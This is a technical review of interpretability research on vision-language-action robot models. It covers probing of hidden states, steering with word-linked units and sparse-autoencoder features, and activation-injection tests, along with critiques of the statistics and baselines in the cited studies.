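Probe accuracy, averaged over the facts of each type, was above 0.90 at most layers for both objects and actions, but clearly lower at the input. Lu and colleagues did not find the order they had expected, in which object facts would be easiest to read in early layers and action facts in later ones, after the network had combined the picture with the instruction. They then connected the best probes to a symbolic program that monitors the robot as it works.

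### What an accuracy of 90% is worth

Suppose a fact is true in 50 of 1,000 frames. A "probe" that ignores the hidden state and always answers "no" is 95% accurate, so a real probe has to beat 95%. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rate on frames where the fact is true with the rate on frames where it is false, makes a real probe easier to distinguish from this constant guess, which scores only 50%.

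| Probe | True frames identified | False frames identified | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no" | 0 of 50 | 950 of 950 | 95% | 50% |
| Reads real information | 40 of 50 | 920 of 950 | 96% | 88% |

Lu and colleagues did not balance true and false frames, and they reported accuracy without a majority-guess baseline, which is the accuracy of always giving the more common answer. Their filter kept facts that were true in as few as 1% of frames, for which always answering "no" is 99% accurate. If a relation covered four facts that were true in 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% of frames, the baseline would average about 91%. An accuracy above 90% therefore does not by itself show that the probes read the scene well.

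The probes on later layers were more accurate than the probes on the input, which is the best sign that they read something from the hidden states. A probe can do as well as always guessing the most common label by setting its weights to zero and relying on its bias *b*. The input probes should therefore have scored at least about that well, so the later probes probably did better than that guess.

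It is less clear what information the later probes use. Only the two black bowls start in different places in different tasks, and the instruction gives the target bowl's location. A probe for inside(bowl, drawer) could therefore succeed by detecting the words "in the top drawer" and whether the robot has picked up the bowl yet, without using the bowl's position in the picture. The action facts are also closely related, because the arm should move towards the plate once the gripper holds the bowl. Every episode was successful, so these events always happened in the same order.

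Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of variation made the probes' task much easier and may have hidden differences between layers. The layers may also show no clear order because each one adds to the hidden state, so a fact that is readable early often stays readable later.

In *STAGE*, Jin, Liang and Shen (2026) controlled for the wording. They kept the scene fixed and changed instructions that identified the target only by its position relative to another object. A linear probe on OpenVLA's hidden states detected the change of target in every case. It also detected the change in examples where a control with only the words, or with a shuffled picture, failed. To pass that test, the hidden states must combine the instruction with the camera image.

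### Predicting how the scene will change

A robot model might also represent what is about to happen. Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, tested this on 400 episodes, 100 from each LIBERO suite. They summarised each frame as *e*ₜ, the average of its image-patch embeddings, and trained probes to predict the change

Δ*e* = *e*ₜ₊ₖ − *e*ₜ

over the next 1, 3, 10 or 30 steps. Predicting the future frame itself would have been too easy, because neighbouring frames are so similar that copying the current one would score well.

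The probes used hidden states from layers 7, 15, 22 and 30, also averaged over the image patches. As a baseline, Molinari and colleagues trained probes on *e*ₜ alone to measure how much of the change can be predicted before the language model processes the image. The best probes on hidden states beat this baseline in all four suites and at every distance. Their *R*² on test data was between 0.09 and 0.18 one step ahead and between 0.52 and 0.67 thirty steps ahead. The longer forecasts did better because most of the change from one frame to the next is noise.

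The information was easiest to read in the middle layers, and non-linear probes were never significantly better than linear ones. The effect was weak in an early version of OpenVLA, so it seems to grow with training on varied robot data. It was also weaker in versions fine-tuned on LIBERO than in the general model, even though the test scenes came from LIBERO.

The evidence seems too weak to support Molinari and colleagues' conclusion that OpenVLA has an internal world model. They compared the best of several probes on hidden states with the best of only two on the embeddings, which gives the hidden states an advantage. Also, OpenVLA's image patches can't depend on the instruction, so the probes could learn only what usually follows in a given scene. For example, if the gripper is open above a bowl, it will probably go down. A model could encode this without being able to predict what would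 happen if the arm did something else.

Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, did test different actions. They used OpenVLA-OFT on a LIBERO task with two mugs and two plates, returned the simulator to 404 saved moments, and tried 32 short movements from each. Their simpler probe predicted the change in a mug's position as

*a* · *z* + *c* · *s*,

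where *z* is a compressed hidden state, *s* describes the movement, and *a* and *c* are learned weights. This formula gives a movement the same effect in every situation. But raising the gripper lifts a mug only if the gripper is holding it. The second probe therefore multiplied the two descriptions, using *z* · *Ls* with a learned grid of weights *L*, so that a movement's effect could depend on the hidden state.

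On new episodes, the second probe predicted how the mugs would move with an *R*² of 0.90 to 0.98, compared with 0.80 to 0.95 for the first. The hidden states therefore contain information about what an action will do in the current situation. This is better evidence for a world model than Molinari and colleagues' result, although it comes from a single task. Jeong and colleagues also read the mugs' current coordinates, with an *R*² between 0.58 and 0.97. However, when they changed the hidden state along the direction that best predicted a quantity, the quantity often moved the wrong way.

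### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Researchers can test for shared geometry without labelling any facts. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) found in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as vision models and language models get larger, they become more alike in which items they represent as close together. The paper suggests that the networks are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. If so, a network that learns from robot movements might end up with a similar geometry.

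Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some of the apparent convergence comes from how it is measured. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), for instance, is about *d*/(*n* + *d*) even for two unrelated sets of *n* random vectors with *d* numbers each. With 1,000 samples and 4,096 numbers per vector, that is 0.80. Real hidden states vary mostly along fewer directions, so the effect is usually smaller, but wider models still get higher scores even when their representations are no more alike. Deeper models also score higher, because researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 such pairs, and the more pairs there are, the higher the best match is likely to be by chance.

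Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling which picture belonged to which text and recomputing the final score many times. If τ is the score that only 5% of the shuffled versions exceed, the corrected score is

max((*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), 0),

where *s* is the original score. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before the correction, CKA rose with the ability of the language model, with a correlation of 0.86. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and they found no systematic increase with model size. But for a measure that only asks whether two models have the same nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis: networks converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

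*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the alignment may reflect spurious correlations, which become more numerous as models grow, and calls for analyzing representations by what they do in a task. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast between them hard to interpret.

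### An agent that learned instructions only by acting

A VLA's backbone is trained on text first, so any geometry it shares with a language model may be left over from that training. *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* avoids this problem by studying an agent whose language network was trained from scratch. The agent moves around BabyAI, a two-dimensional grid world with coloured balls, boxes and keys, and has six possible actions, such as turning left or picking up an object. It learned by imitating 10,000 demonstrations. Its visual layers were partly pretrained on labelled photographs, but it learned what the instructions meant only by learning to act on them.

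The 108 instructions covered every combination of six phrases ("go to", "move towards", "pick up", "escape from", "stay away" and "avoid"), three objects and six colours. The trained agents succeeded in 85 to 95% of cases, depending on the type of task. They represented each instruction as 128 numbers, which the researchers compared with the representations of the same sentences in language and vision-language models.

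They used precision at *k*, or P@*k*. For each instruction, they found the *k* nearest neighbours in both models and computed

P@*k* = (number of neighbours in common)/*k*,

then averaged over all instructions. Wang and colleagues used essentially the same measure to compare captions with pictures. The abstract gives a P@15 of 0.70 to 0.73 between the agent and the language models Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, as well as the vision-language model BLIP. The detailed results are slightly lower, at 0.66 to 0.70. The three language models scored 0.83 to 0.93 with each other, while the agent scored only 0.31 with CLIP and 0.35 with BERT.

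Each instruction has 107 possible neighbours, so a random set of 15 would contain any particular one with a probability of 15/107, or 0.14. The agreement is about five times this chance level, and the paper's shuffling test confirms that it isn't an accident.

However, the 108 instructions are made from the same few words, and each shares its phrase with 17 others. If two models both grouped instructions by phrase but arranged each group at random, each of one model's *k* neighbours would have a *k*/17 chance of being among the other's.

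| *k* | Agent and Llama | Agent and BLIP | Chance | Same phrase groups, random order within them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.59 |
| 15 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.88 |

These imaginary models would score about as well as the real ones at *k* = 1 and better at every larger *k*. The real models may share something other than phrase groups, such as groups by colour, but agreement on coarse groups of this kind is enough to explain the scores. The agent and Llama had the same nearest neighbour for only about 5 of the 108 instructions.

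Gröger and colleagues warn that grouped data require restricted shuffling. Here, exchanging instructions only within each group would test whether the models also agree on the finer order within it. The researchers comparing the models instead shuffled all the instructions freely and used random vectors as their only baseline. A baseline that counted shared words would show how much of the agreement comes from similar wording.

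They also tried to rotate the agent's representations onto those of each model. The remaining mismatch was 0.75 to 0.80 for the three language models and above 0.85 for BLIP, where 1.0 is the level for random vectors. So BLIP shares many of the agent's neighbours but little of its overall geometry, much as the Aristotelian hypothesis would predict.

The result still matters because training an agent to act led it to organise instructions partly as models trained on text do. But the comparison covers only the instructions, which the agent processes before combining them with the picture, so it can't show whether the agent's representations of camera images, joint readings or movements have a similar geometry.

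### Separate facts or recombinable parts

None of these experiments shows that a robot model represents a scene with combinatorial structure. The label on(bowl, plate) looks like a sentence, with a relation and two objects in different roles, but Lu and colleagues supplied that notation. Their probes learned a separate row of weights for each fact, so a network that stored "bowl on plate" as a single code, unrelated to its code for "bowl on cabinet", could have produced the same accuracy. Testing a probe for "on" with new pairs of objects would distinguish such a network from one with combinatorial structure, but in the Spatial suite the robot only moves a bowl.

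The relation test by Jin and colleagues comes closest to showing a language-like representation, because OpenVLA has to combine the relation, the other object and the picture to determine which object an instruction means. But the probe decodes only which object is meant. This doesn't show whether OpenVLA has separate parts for the relation and the objects or has learned which target goes with each familiar combination of words and scene.

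The BabyAI instructions consist of parts that can be recombined, but the agent practised all 108 combinations, and P@*k* doesn't measure whether it represents the parts separately. The researchers could test this by training the agent without any instructions about red keys. If it had separate representations of "red" and "key", it should then be able to fetch a red key the first time someone asks for one.

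## Changing a concept inside the model and watching the robot

Researchers test whether a robot uses the information that probes find by changing a hidden state while the model runs and watching what the arm does. In two robot models, activating units associated with words such as "slow" changed the movement, sometimes in the way the word suggests. But researchers often couldn't predict the effect from the word, and they got better control by using directions in the hidden state that they had fitted to the robot's own behaviour.

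### How steering works

Researchers call this kind of intervention steering. In its simplest form, they choose a direction *v* in the space of hidden states and add a multiple of it at one layer:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*.

The strength *α* sets the size of the push, and a negative value pushes the opposite way.

The effect of steering is easy to calculate in the last layer of a model that outputs action tokens. The model scores token *j* with *u*ⱼ · *h*, so adding *αv* to *h* changes the score by *α*(*u*ⱼ · *v*). Suppose *u* · *v* is 0.3 for the token that codes a long forward movement and −0.1 for a short one. With *α* = 5, the first score rises by 1.5 and the second falls by 0.5. The long movement gains 2 relative to the short one, which multiplies its odds over the short one by e², or about 7.4. A change in an earlier layer passes through further attention and feed-forward layers, so researchers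 have to run the model to find its effect.

Steering a concept is stronger evidence than reading it with a probe because the picture and instruction stay the same, so any difference in the predicted movement must come from the change to the hidden state. A probe for "moving slowly", by contrast, might succeed only because the state encodes a nearby obstacle that made the human operators slow down.

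Pushing the model's internal state far in any direction can produce states that never occurred in training, and the arm may then behave oddly whatever the direction means. Researchers can control for this by pushing the same distance in a random direction. Even if the random push doesn't produce the same effect, the result shows only that the model can respond to the original direction. Researchers can test whether the model normally relies on that direction by removing it from the internal state.

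Häon and colleagues steered with the feed-forward units whose vocabulary they had analysed. They picked a set *S* of units and fixed the activity of each at *α*, whatever the input. With *f*ᵢ(*x*) as a unit's usual activity and *w*ᵢ as its value vector, this changes the layer's output by

Σ (*α* − *f*ᵢ(*x*)) *w*ᵢ, summed over the units in *S*.

The researchers chose each unit by the words it favours, without checking which movements accompanied its activity. If units that favour "fast" make the arm move faster, this is evidence that the network links the word to the movement.

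### "Fast" and "slow" in simulation

Häon and colleagues first tested a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO-Long. They hand-picked clusters of 10 or 20 units for "fast" and for "slow" and tried strengths from 2 to 20. At each setting, they ran each of the ten tasks ten times. The gripper moved further with the "fast" units than with the "slow" ones, by 27.73% on average and up to 148.54%.

They report *p* < 0.001 for all ten matched comparisons. But the effect sizes range from −0.091 to 1.419 standard deviations, so in at least one comparison the "slow" units apparently produced slightly more movement. With 100 paired runs, an effect of 0.091 would normally give a *t* value of 0.091 × √100 = 0.91, far below the roughly 3.4 needed for *p* < 0.001. The test probably counted time steps as independent observations, which would make the differences look more certain than they are. The 27.73%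 figure compares two interventions with each other, so it doesn't show whether "fast" sped the arm up or "slow" held it back.

In a second experiment, an algorithm grouped units with similar top words, and the researchers activated the groups closest to "up". The gripper's average displacement along the y-axis was 0.007 with units from the first half of the network, 0.086 with those from the second half and 0.098 with those from the whole network. The larger effect of units in the second half makes sense because they have a more direct path to the output. However, the vertical axis in LIBERO is normally z, so it isn't clear that the arm went up.

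### "Low" and "slow" on a real arm

The next trials used π0-FAST and a UR5, an industrial arm with six joints. The model's training data did not include this setup, so Häon and colleagues fine-tuned the model on their own recordings. In 75 of these, the arm lifted a toy penguin into a basket along a low, medium or high path. In another 120, the arm put a toy seal on a plate at a slow, medium or fast speed. The instructions never mentioned height or speed, so the fine-tuning could not have taught the model to connect "low" with a low path.

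For each cluster, the researchers chose the six units whose top ten tokens included the most matching keywords and set their activity to 10. The keywords for the penguin were "low" and "high". For the seal, they were "slow" and "safe" for one cluster and "fast" and "risk" for the other. The researchers used three baselines: no intervention, six random units set to 10, and a changed prompt such as "low place penguin in basket". They ran each condition ten times.

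Steering the "low" units produced the lowest paths overall, and steering the "slow" units produced the slowest movements. Steering the "high", "fast" or random units produced movements similar to those with no intervention. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model's default movement may already count as high and fast. Changing the prompt had less effect than steering.

In the height test, the steered model controlled the arm. In the speed test, the arm always carried out the unsteered movement, and the researchers recorded what the model predicted under the other conditions at the same moments. The predictions at each moment were therefore based on the same pictures, which makes the comparison fair. But the arm never moved under the influence of the "slow" units, so the test can't show whether it would have finished the task slowly or stopped halfway.

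Any damage to the model's predictions might make the arm move lower and more slowly, which would be a less interesting explanation for both successes. The random units are evidence against this, but the researchers used only one set of six, and setting them to the same activity doesn't guarantee a push of the same size.

Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, saw a similar asymmetry when they tried the method on π0.5 in LIBERO. The robot stayed under a 10 cm limit on lifting the object in about 74% of runs, but never met a 20 cm minimum.

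Some units link words directly to movements. One unit in the "slow" cluster has "slow" and "slowly" among its top ten tokens, along with four action tokens. One in the "fast" cluster has two action tokens alongside "fast" and "faster". Each unit is associated with both words and movements, as we would expect if the model used a shared code for them. But these are only two of the 24 units in the robot trials, and the researchers did not check whether the action tokens stand for slow or fast movements.

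### What a sparse autoencoder does

A network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions if it gives them directions that are not quite at right angles. This is called superposition, and *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) gives it as the reason why no single number in a robot model's hidden state has a meaning that people can name. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, tries to recover the separate concepts. It turns a hidden state *h* into a list of feature activities *z* and then rebuilds the state from them:

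*z* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ), *ĥ* = *W*ₔ*z* + *b*ₔ.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of *W*ₔ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises the error ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² while keeping most entries of *z* at zero, either by penalising active features or by keeping only the *k* largest entries.

For example, suppose a hidden state has two numbers and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). For the state (1.2, 1.6), the dot products with these directions are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. If only the feature with the largest product may stay active, the autoencoder rebuilds the state exactly, as 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). The first two features together could also rebuild it, but the autoencoder uses the third because one active feature is sparser than two. This doesn't prove that the network itself represents one concept with that direction.

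An autoencoder's features come without labels. Researchers can interpret a feature in a language model by reading the passages that activate it most, but in a robot model they usually have to watch recordings and work out what the moments when the feature is active have in common.

### Features learned from text that move a gripper

If words and movements share a code, features learned only from text should be able to steer a robot. Khan, Boskov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Controlling Vision–Language–Action Policies through Sparse Latent Directions*, using Magma, a robot model built on the language model Llama 3 8B Instruct. They took an autoencoder that had already learned features from layer 25 of Llama and inserted it at the same layer of Magma, without training it on robot data.

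The researchers then collected pairs of similar scenes that differed in whether the gripper should open or close. They subtracted the feature activities for "close" from those for "open" and averaged the differences to get a steering vector in feature space. While the robot worked, they encoded Magma's hidden state, added a multiple of this vector, decoded the result and replaced the original state with it.

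In a simulated task of putting a carrot on a plate, the steered robot opened its gripper more often. Feature 4909 differed most between the two kinds of scene, and amplifying it strongly affected the gripper. But amplifying it also activated many other features, so Khan and colleagues could not isolate its effect.

The result suggests that Magma controls its gripper partly along directions that Llama 3 already used for text, but it doesn't show that Magma uses its representation of the word "open". The autoencoder has more than 63,000 features for a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, so combinations of them could approximate almost any direction, including one that robot training created. The researchers chose their combination using robot scenes rather than words. They also compared the steered model only with a baseline. They didn't test the model with the decoded state put back unsteered,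 so some of the effect might come from decoding errors.

The large role of a single feature is harder to explain as a coincidence. Khan and colleagues do not say which passages of text activate feature 4909. Passages about opening or letting go would be strong evidence of a shared code. If the passages were unrelated to those ideas, robot training probably repurposed an existing direction, much as OpenVLA's developers repurposed rare vocabulary entries.

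### General and memorised features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on the hidden states of robot models, mainly π0.5. They averaged the states of all tokens at each time step, so a feature describes a whole moment instead of a single word or image patch. In a sample of 120 features, they matched 95 to a recognisable event or visual state.

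A recognisable feature may still be useful only in one situation. Swann and colleagues call a feature general if it responds to the same kind of event, such as a grasp, across many different episodes. A memorised feature is tied to a particular episode, scene or narrow variant of a task, and often stays active throughout. They labelled 30 features by hand and trained a classifier to sort the rest. For LIBERO, it computes

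*P*(general) = σ(−4.20 + 1.89*o* + 1.80*c* + 0.52*a* − 0.36*r*),

where *c* is the share of episodes in which the feature is ever active. The other three are averages over those episodes: *o* is how many times it switches on, *a* is its peak activity, and *r* is the fraction of the episode that each active period lasts. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) has since used the same four measures, with some additions, to compare VLAs with world action models.

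| Model and recordings | Active features | General | Memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 7,175 | 188 | 97.4% |
| π0.5, DROID | 6,649 | 719 | 89.2% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 9,389 | 42 | 99.6% |

The classifier probably overstates memorisation. For example, a feature that marks the end of any task could have a peak activity of 1 and switch on once in every episode, for a fifth of the episode's length. The sum would be −4.20 + 1.89 + 1.80 + 0.52 − 0.07 = −0.06, which gives a probability of 0.48, so the classifier would count the feature as memorised. Swann and colleagues acknowledge that features active only at the start or end of many episodes don't fit their two categories well.

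Some of the memorisation may also come from the autoencoder. With 2,048 features and only 1,693 LIBERO episodes, it can reduce its error by giving some episodes their own features, even if π0.5 doesn't store them separately. DROID had a larger share of general features, which is consistent with varied training data making features more general, although DROID and LIBERO had separate classifiers. Knowledge insulation, which protects the backbone from the action expert's training signal, was associated with a slightly higher median probability that a feature was general (0.206, compared with 0.179 to 0.190).

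Swann and colleagues amplified two general features in π0.5, testing each on three LIBERO tasks, and the results supported the interpretation of both. One feature is active when the gripper is above an object it is about to grasp. Amplifying it made the robot move to the object and hover there. The other is active while the robot carries something, and more strongly as it nears the destination. Amplifying it made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, in one case pushing the basket out of the way. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports that Swann's group has also used features to change which object a real DROID robot chose when it had no instruction.

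The carrying feature has some of the role-filler independence of language, because it marks the same stage of a task whether the robot carries a bowl, a mug or a can of soup. But researchers named it by watching the robot, not from the model's vocabulary. Many other features with equally clear patterns had weak or unpredictable effects when amplified.

### Features that respond to events

Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind *STAGE*, wanted to select features without watching video for each one. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, they used an algorithm that picks the fewest points on the gripper's path needed to reproduce it closely with straight lines. These points often mark an approach, a grasp or a release. The team grouped similar points within each task into events and ranked features by how clearly their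 activity spiked, rose or fell at those events.

They then changed one feature at a time:

*h*′ = *h* + (*α* − 1)*z*ᵢ*d*ᵢ,

where *z*ᵢ is the feature's activity and *d*ᵢ its direction. Setting *α* to 0 removes the feature, and a value above 1 amplifies it. The rest of the hidden state stays intact, including whatever the autoencoder fails to capture. The table shows average success across the four LIBERO suites after removing single features. For π0.5, it gives one of the four layers they tested in each part of the model.

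| Part of the model | No change | Event features | Most active features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |

In OpenVLA, features that change at events mattered more than features that are just very active. No single feature mattered much in π0.5's backbone, but in its action expert, removing almost any highly ranked feature stopped the robot from succeeding, so we can infer little from this about what each feature represents. In both OpenVLA and the action expert, features chosen for one task were about as important for other tasks in the same suite.

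Smaller changes were more informative. Multiplying one feature in the action expert by 1.5 made the robot lift a bowl 7.2 cm higher on average, and the robot completed the task in all 20 trials. In another task, changing a different feature raised the lift by 6.1 cm, with success in all 30 trials. The ranking had selected the first feature, but the second came from a random sample.

The researchers told π0.5, running on a real ALOHA robot, to approach either red or yellow chips. Suppressing selected features moved the gripper further from the correct chips, but the researchers could not reliably control which colour it approached. They say the meaning of individual features remains unclear.

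### Broken reconstructions and missing effects

An autoencoder can reproduce a model's hidden states almost perfectly and still lose information the robot needs. When Jin and colleagues replaced OpenVLA's states at layer 16 with reconstructions that captured 99.9% of the variance, the success rate fell from 68% to 0%. In π0.5, the success rate stayed above 95% at every layer they tested. They attribute OpenVLA's failures to small errors that can shift its choice of action bins. The arm then often barely moves, so the next picture looks the same and the model repeats the mistake.

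If small disturbances can make OpenVLA stall, changing units that favour "slow" might reduce its movement simply by disturbing the model, whatever those units represent. The simulated comparison between "fast" and "slow" units does not rule this out.

Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 autoencoders on five robot models: π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT, GR00T N1.5 (an earlier NVIDIA model), and two small VLAs, X-VLA and SmolVLA. They tested whether a model could still work from reconstructions of each token's state, and from reconstructions of the average state across its action tokens.

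| Model | Success with separate tokens | Success with averaged tokens |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 81% | 3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 80% | 7% |
| X-VLA | 51% | 80% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 80% | 83% |
| SmolVLA | 67% | 66% |

In π0.5, averaging removes the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. The collapse in OpenVLA-OFT disappeared when the researchers inserted the reconstruction together with the part of the original state that the autoencoder had missed, but they do not report the same recovery for π0.5. These results don't invalidate Swann and colleagues' steering, because it added a direction to the original states instead of replacing them. But their averaged features could miss distinctions between tokens that the robot depends on.

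Grant and colleagues also removed single features associated with 79 concepts, including motions, objects and spatial relations. Depending on the model, this had no effect in 28 to 92% of concept-task combinations. They conclude that several features often carry the same concept, so a missing effect doesn't show that the model ignores that concept. Large effects are also hard to interpret, because in most layers of π0.5's action expert, at least 40% of removals cut the success rate by 50 percentage points or more. A feature labelled "bowl" could pass a causal test there merely because the robot can't move properly without it.

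### Fitting the direction to behaviour

Buurmeijer and colleagues first chose the quantity they wanted to control, then trained a linear probe to read it. In OpenVLA, π0, π0-FAST and π0.5, probes on the averaged hidden states recovered the gripper's position with an *R*² of 0.81 to 1.00 and its orientation with an *R*² of 0.53 to 0.99. The probes were less accurate for the next movement command, and the accuracy was about a third lower on real DROID recordings than in LIBERO.

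In an earlier abstract, Buurmeijer and colleagues described features relevant to action as poorly separable in OpenVLA but easy to recover from π0.5. In the revised paper, they found readable information in both types of model, and its readability differed more between simulated and real recordings than between architectures. OpenVLA's recordings came only from real robots, so the data may partly explain why its design seemed weaker.

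To steer, they used the smallest change that brings the probe's prediction within a chosen range. If the prediction *ŷ* = *w* · *h* + *b* exceeds an upper limit *m*, they add

*u* = (*m* − *ŷ*)*w* / ‖*w*‖².

For example, suppose *w* is (2, −1) and the probe predicts a lift of 0.15 m where the limit is 0.10 m. Then *u* = −0.05 × (2, −1) / 5 = (−0.02, 0.01), and *w* · *u* = −0.05, so the new prediction is 0.10 m. If the prediction is already within the range, nothing changes. This method guarantees that the probe's prediction ends up within the range, but not that the robot behaves accordingly, so the researchers also tested π0.5 on tasks. The wine bottle test used 100 simulated runs per method, and the other tests used 50 runs per method on a real robot.

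| Preferred behaviour | No steering | Changed prompt | Word-based units | Fitted direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle at its base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Grasp a mug of coffee by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Choose a banana over a fork for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Choose a glass bowl over a plastic one for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The word-based units, which follow Häon and colleagues' method, improved results in three tests and worsened them in the fourth. The fitted directions did best in every test, but they used recordings of the robot's unsteered behaviour on the same tasks, which the word-based method does not need. In the blender and oven tests, the robot succeeded if it handled the chosen object, even if it did not complete the whole task.

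The fitted directions give good control but aren't necessarily more language-like. A probe trained on runs in one scene could learn a direction for the banana, its place on the table, or the path towards it. Grant and colleagues make the same objection to steering single features.

### What a word label is worth

A feature's word label is useful as a prediction of what the robot will do when the feature becomes more active. "Slow" is a weak prediction because it fits both a robot carefully carrying a full cup and one jammed against a drawer, since both make small movements. Häon and colleagues warn that their clusters can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that the same vector can have different effects in different models or tasks.

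The paper's clusters show how the ambiguity arises. Three of the six units in the "slow" cluster favour "safe" rather than "slow". Two of the six in the "low" cluster also have "high" among their top tokens, so they may represent height in general rather than a low position. Language models often represent opposites similarly because they occur in similar sentences, even though a robot has to distinguish them.

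A label from the vocabulary is easier to test than one from video because it exists before the robot moves, so the experiment can prove it wrong, as it did for "high" and "fast". A label from video describes what the researchers have already seen, and a researcher searching for a "high" feature could easily have given that name to the random feature that raised the bowl by 6.1 cm, although that feature might stand for a longer path or a delayed release.

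A better test would choose the label in advance, measure several aspects of the robot's behaviour and compare the result with many random changes of the same size. Units for "careful" should reduce speed without reducing success, while units that make the robot stall should reduce both. The trial with "low" comes closest, because the steered model controlled a real arm and the result matched a word chosen beforehand. The trial with "slow" can't distinguish careful movement from a stall, because the arm never made the steered movements.

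## Whether movements follow the instruction or a remembered position

In LIBERO's recordings, an object with a given name is usually in the same place on the table. A robot model can therefore succeed by learning either to find the soup or to move to where the soup usually stands. To tell which a model has learned, researchers have moved objects, changed instructions and replaced whole sets of hidden states. After fine-tuning on narrow data, several models send the arm to where the named object used to be. Most of them still depend on the instruction, but they seem to use it mainly to select among familiar movements.

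### Injecting one task into another

The most drastic of these tests is activation injection. In the November 2026 version of their study, Grant and colleagues recorded a model's hidden states *H* while it completed task A. They then ran the model on task B, with B's scene and B's instruction, and at every time step *t* overwrote its states at chosen layers with the recorded ones:

*H*(B, *t*) ← *H*(A, *t*).

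If the recorded states represented a goal such as "put the bowl on the plate", the arm might look for a bowl in the new scene, whereas it should repeat the movements of task A if they represented a path. In π0.5, the researchers overwrote the states at all 50 action positions in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers and did not change the image or instruction tokens.

To score the result, they compared the direction of each movement *a* under injection with the movements from ordinary runs of the two tasks:

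Δ = cos(*a*, *a* from task A) − cos(*a*, *a* from task B).

A positive Δ means that the arm moved more as it had in task A. They treated steps with Δ between −0.05 and 0.05 as ties and left them out:

override rate = P(Δ > 0.05, given that |Δ| > 0.05).

Leaving out ties can change the override rate a lot. Suppose that 60 of 100 steps are ties, 38 favour task A and 2 favour task B. The override rate is then 38/40, or 95%, although the arm clearly followed task A in only 38 of the 100 steps. Grant and colleagues therefore also report how often Δ is above zero across all steps, including ties.

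| Model | Success at the instructed task | Override rate, ties left out | Override rate, all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 2.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| X-VLA | 0.0% | 99.8% | 52.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5.0% | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 0.0% | 57.0% | 6.7% |
| SmolVLA | 0.0% | 52.1% | 52.1% |

The π0.5 figures come from 1,968 episodes. Ties made up only 0.3% of steps in π0.5, compared with 60% in X-VLA. The last column mixes two measures because it uses the gripper's velocity for X-VLA and GR00T N1.5 instead of the movement commands. SmolVLA's score classifies whole episodes and has no ties. In π0.5, random states of the same size gave an override rate of 45.5% over 200 episodes, about what is expected by chance, so the effect depends on what the recorded states contain.

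However, the result for π0.5 is less surprising than it looks. Injecting hidden states at the last layer comes close to replaying the recorded movements, because the network then only has to convert those states into movement values. Grant and colleagues confirmed this by also reusing the action expert's starting noise from task A, which made the model's output match the original movement exactly. A replayed movement goes to the same place whatever is on the table. The 99.6% result shows that the last layers contain a specific movement instead of a goal that the model could apply to a new scene, but it can't show how much π0.5 used the scene when it computed that movement.

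SmolVLA's lower rate is also hard to interpret. Grant and colleagues attribute it to the way SmolVLA interleaves its language and action layers, but in this model they could replace only what each feed-forward layer adds to the hidden state, which is a weaker intervention than replacing the whole state. Comparing the two parts of SmolVLA is more informative. Injecting into its action expert gave an override rate of 78.6% and tended to send the arm to the wrong place, while injecting into its vision-language backbone gave a rate of 25.6% and tended to make the arm stall.

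### The same test on a real arm

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a UR10e, an industrial arm, after fine-tuning π0.5 on 335 recordings of seven tabletop tasks. They told the robot to put a plush toy in a bowl and injected the states for stacking two blocks. The arm stacked the blocks in 26 of 26 runs. When they swapped the instruction and the injected states, it put the toy in the bowl in 18 of 26 runs. In the other eight, it reached for the toy first but failed to grip the soft material. Without injection, or with random states of the same size, the robot performed the task it had not been told to do once in 97 runs.

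They then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from where it had been during the recording. In all 50 runs, the injected arm went to the recorded position. It closed on empty air, or picked up the wrong block if one was there. When two blocks had changed places, the arm stacked them smoothly in the wrong order.

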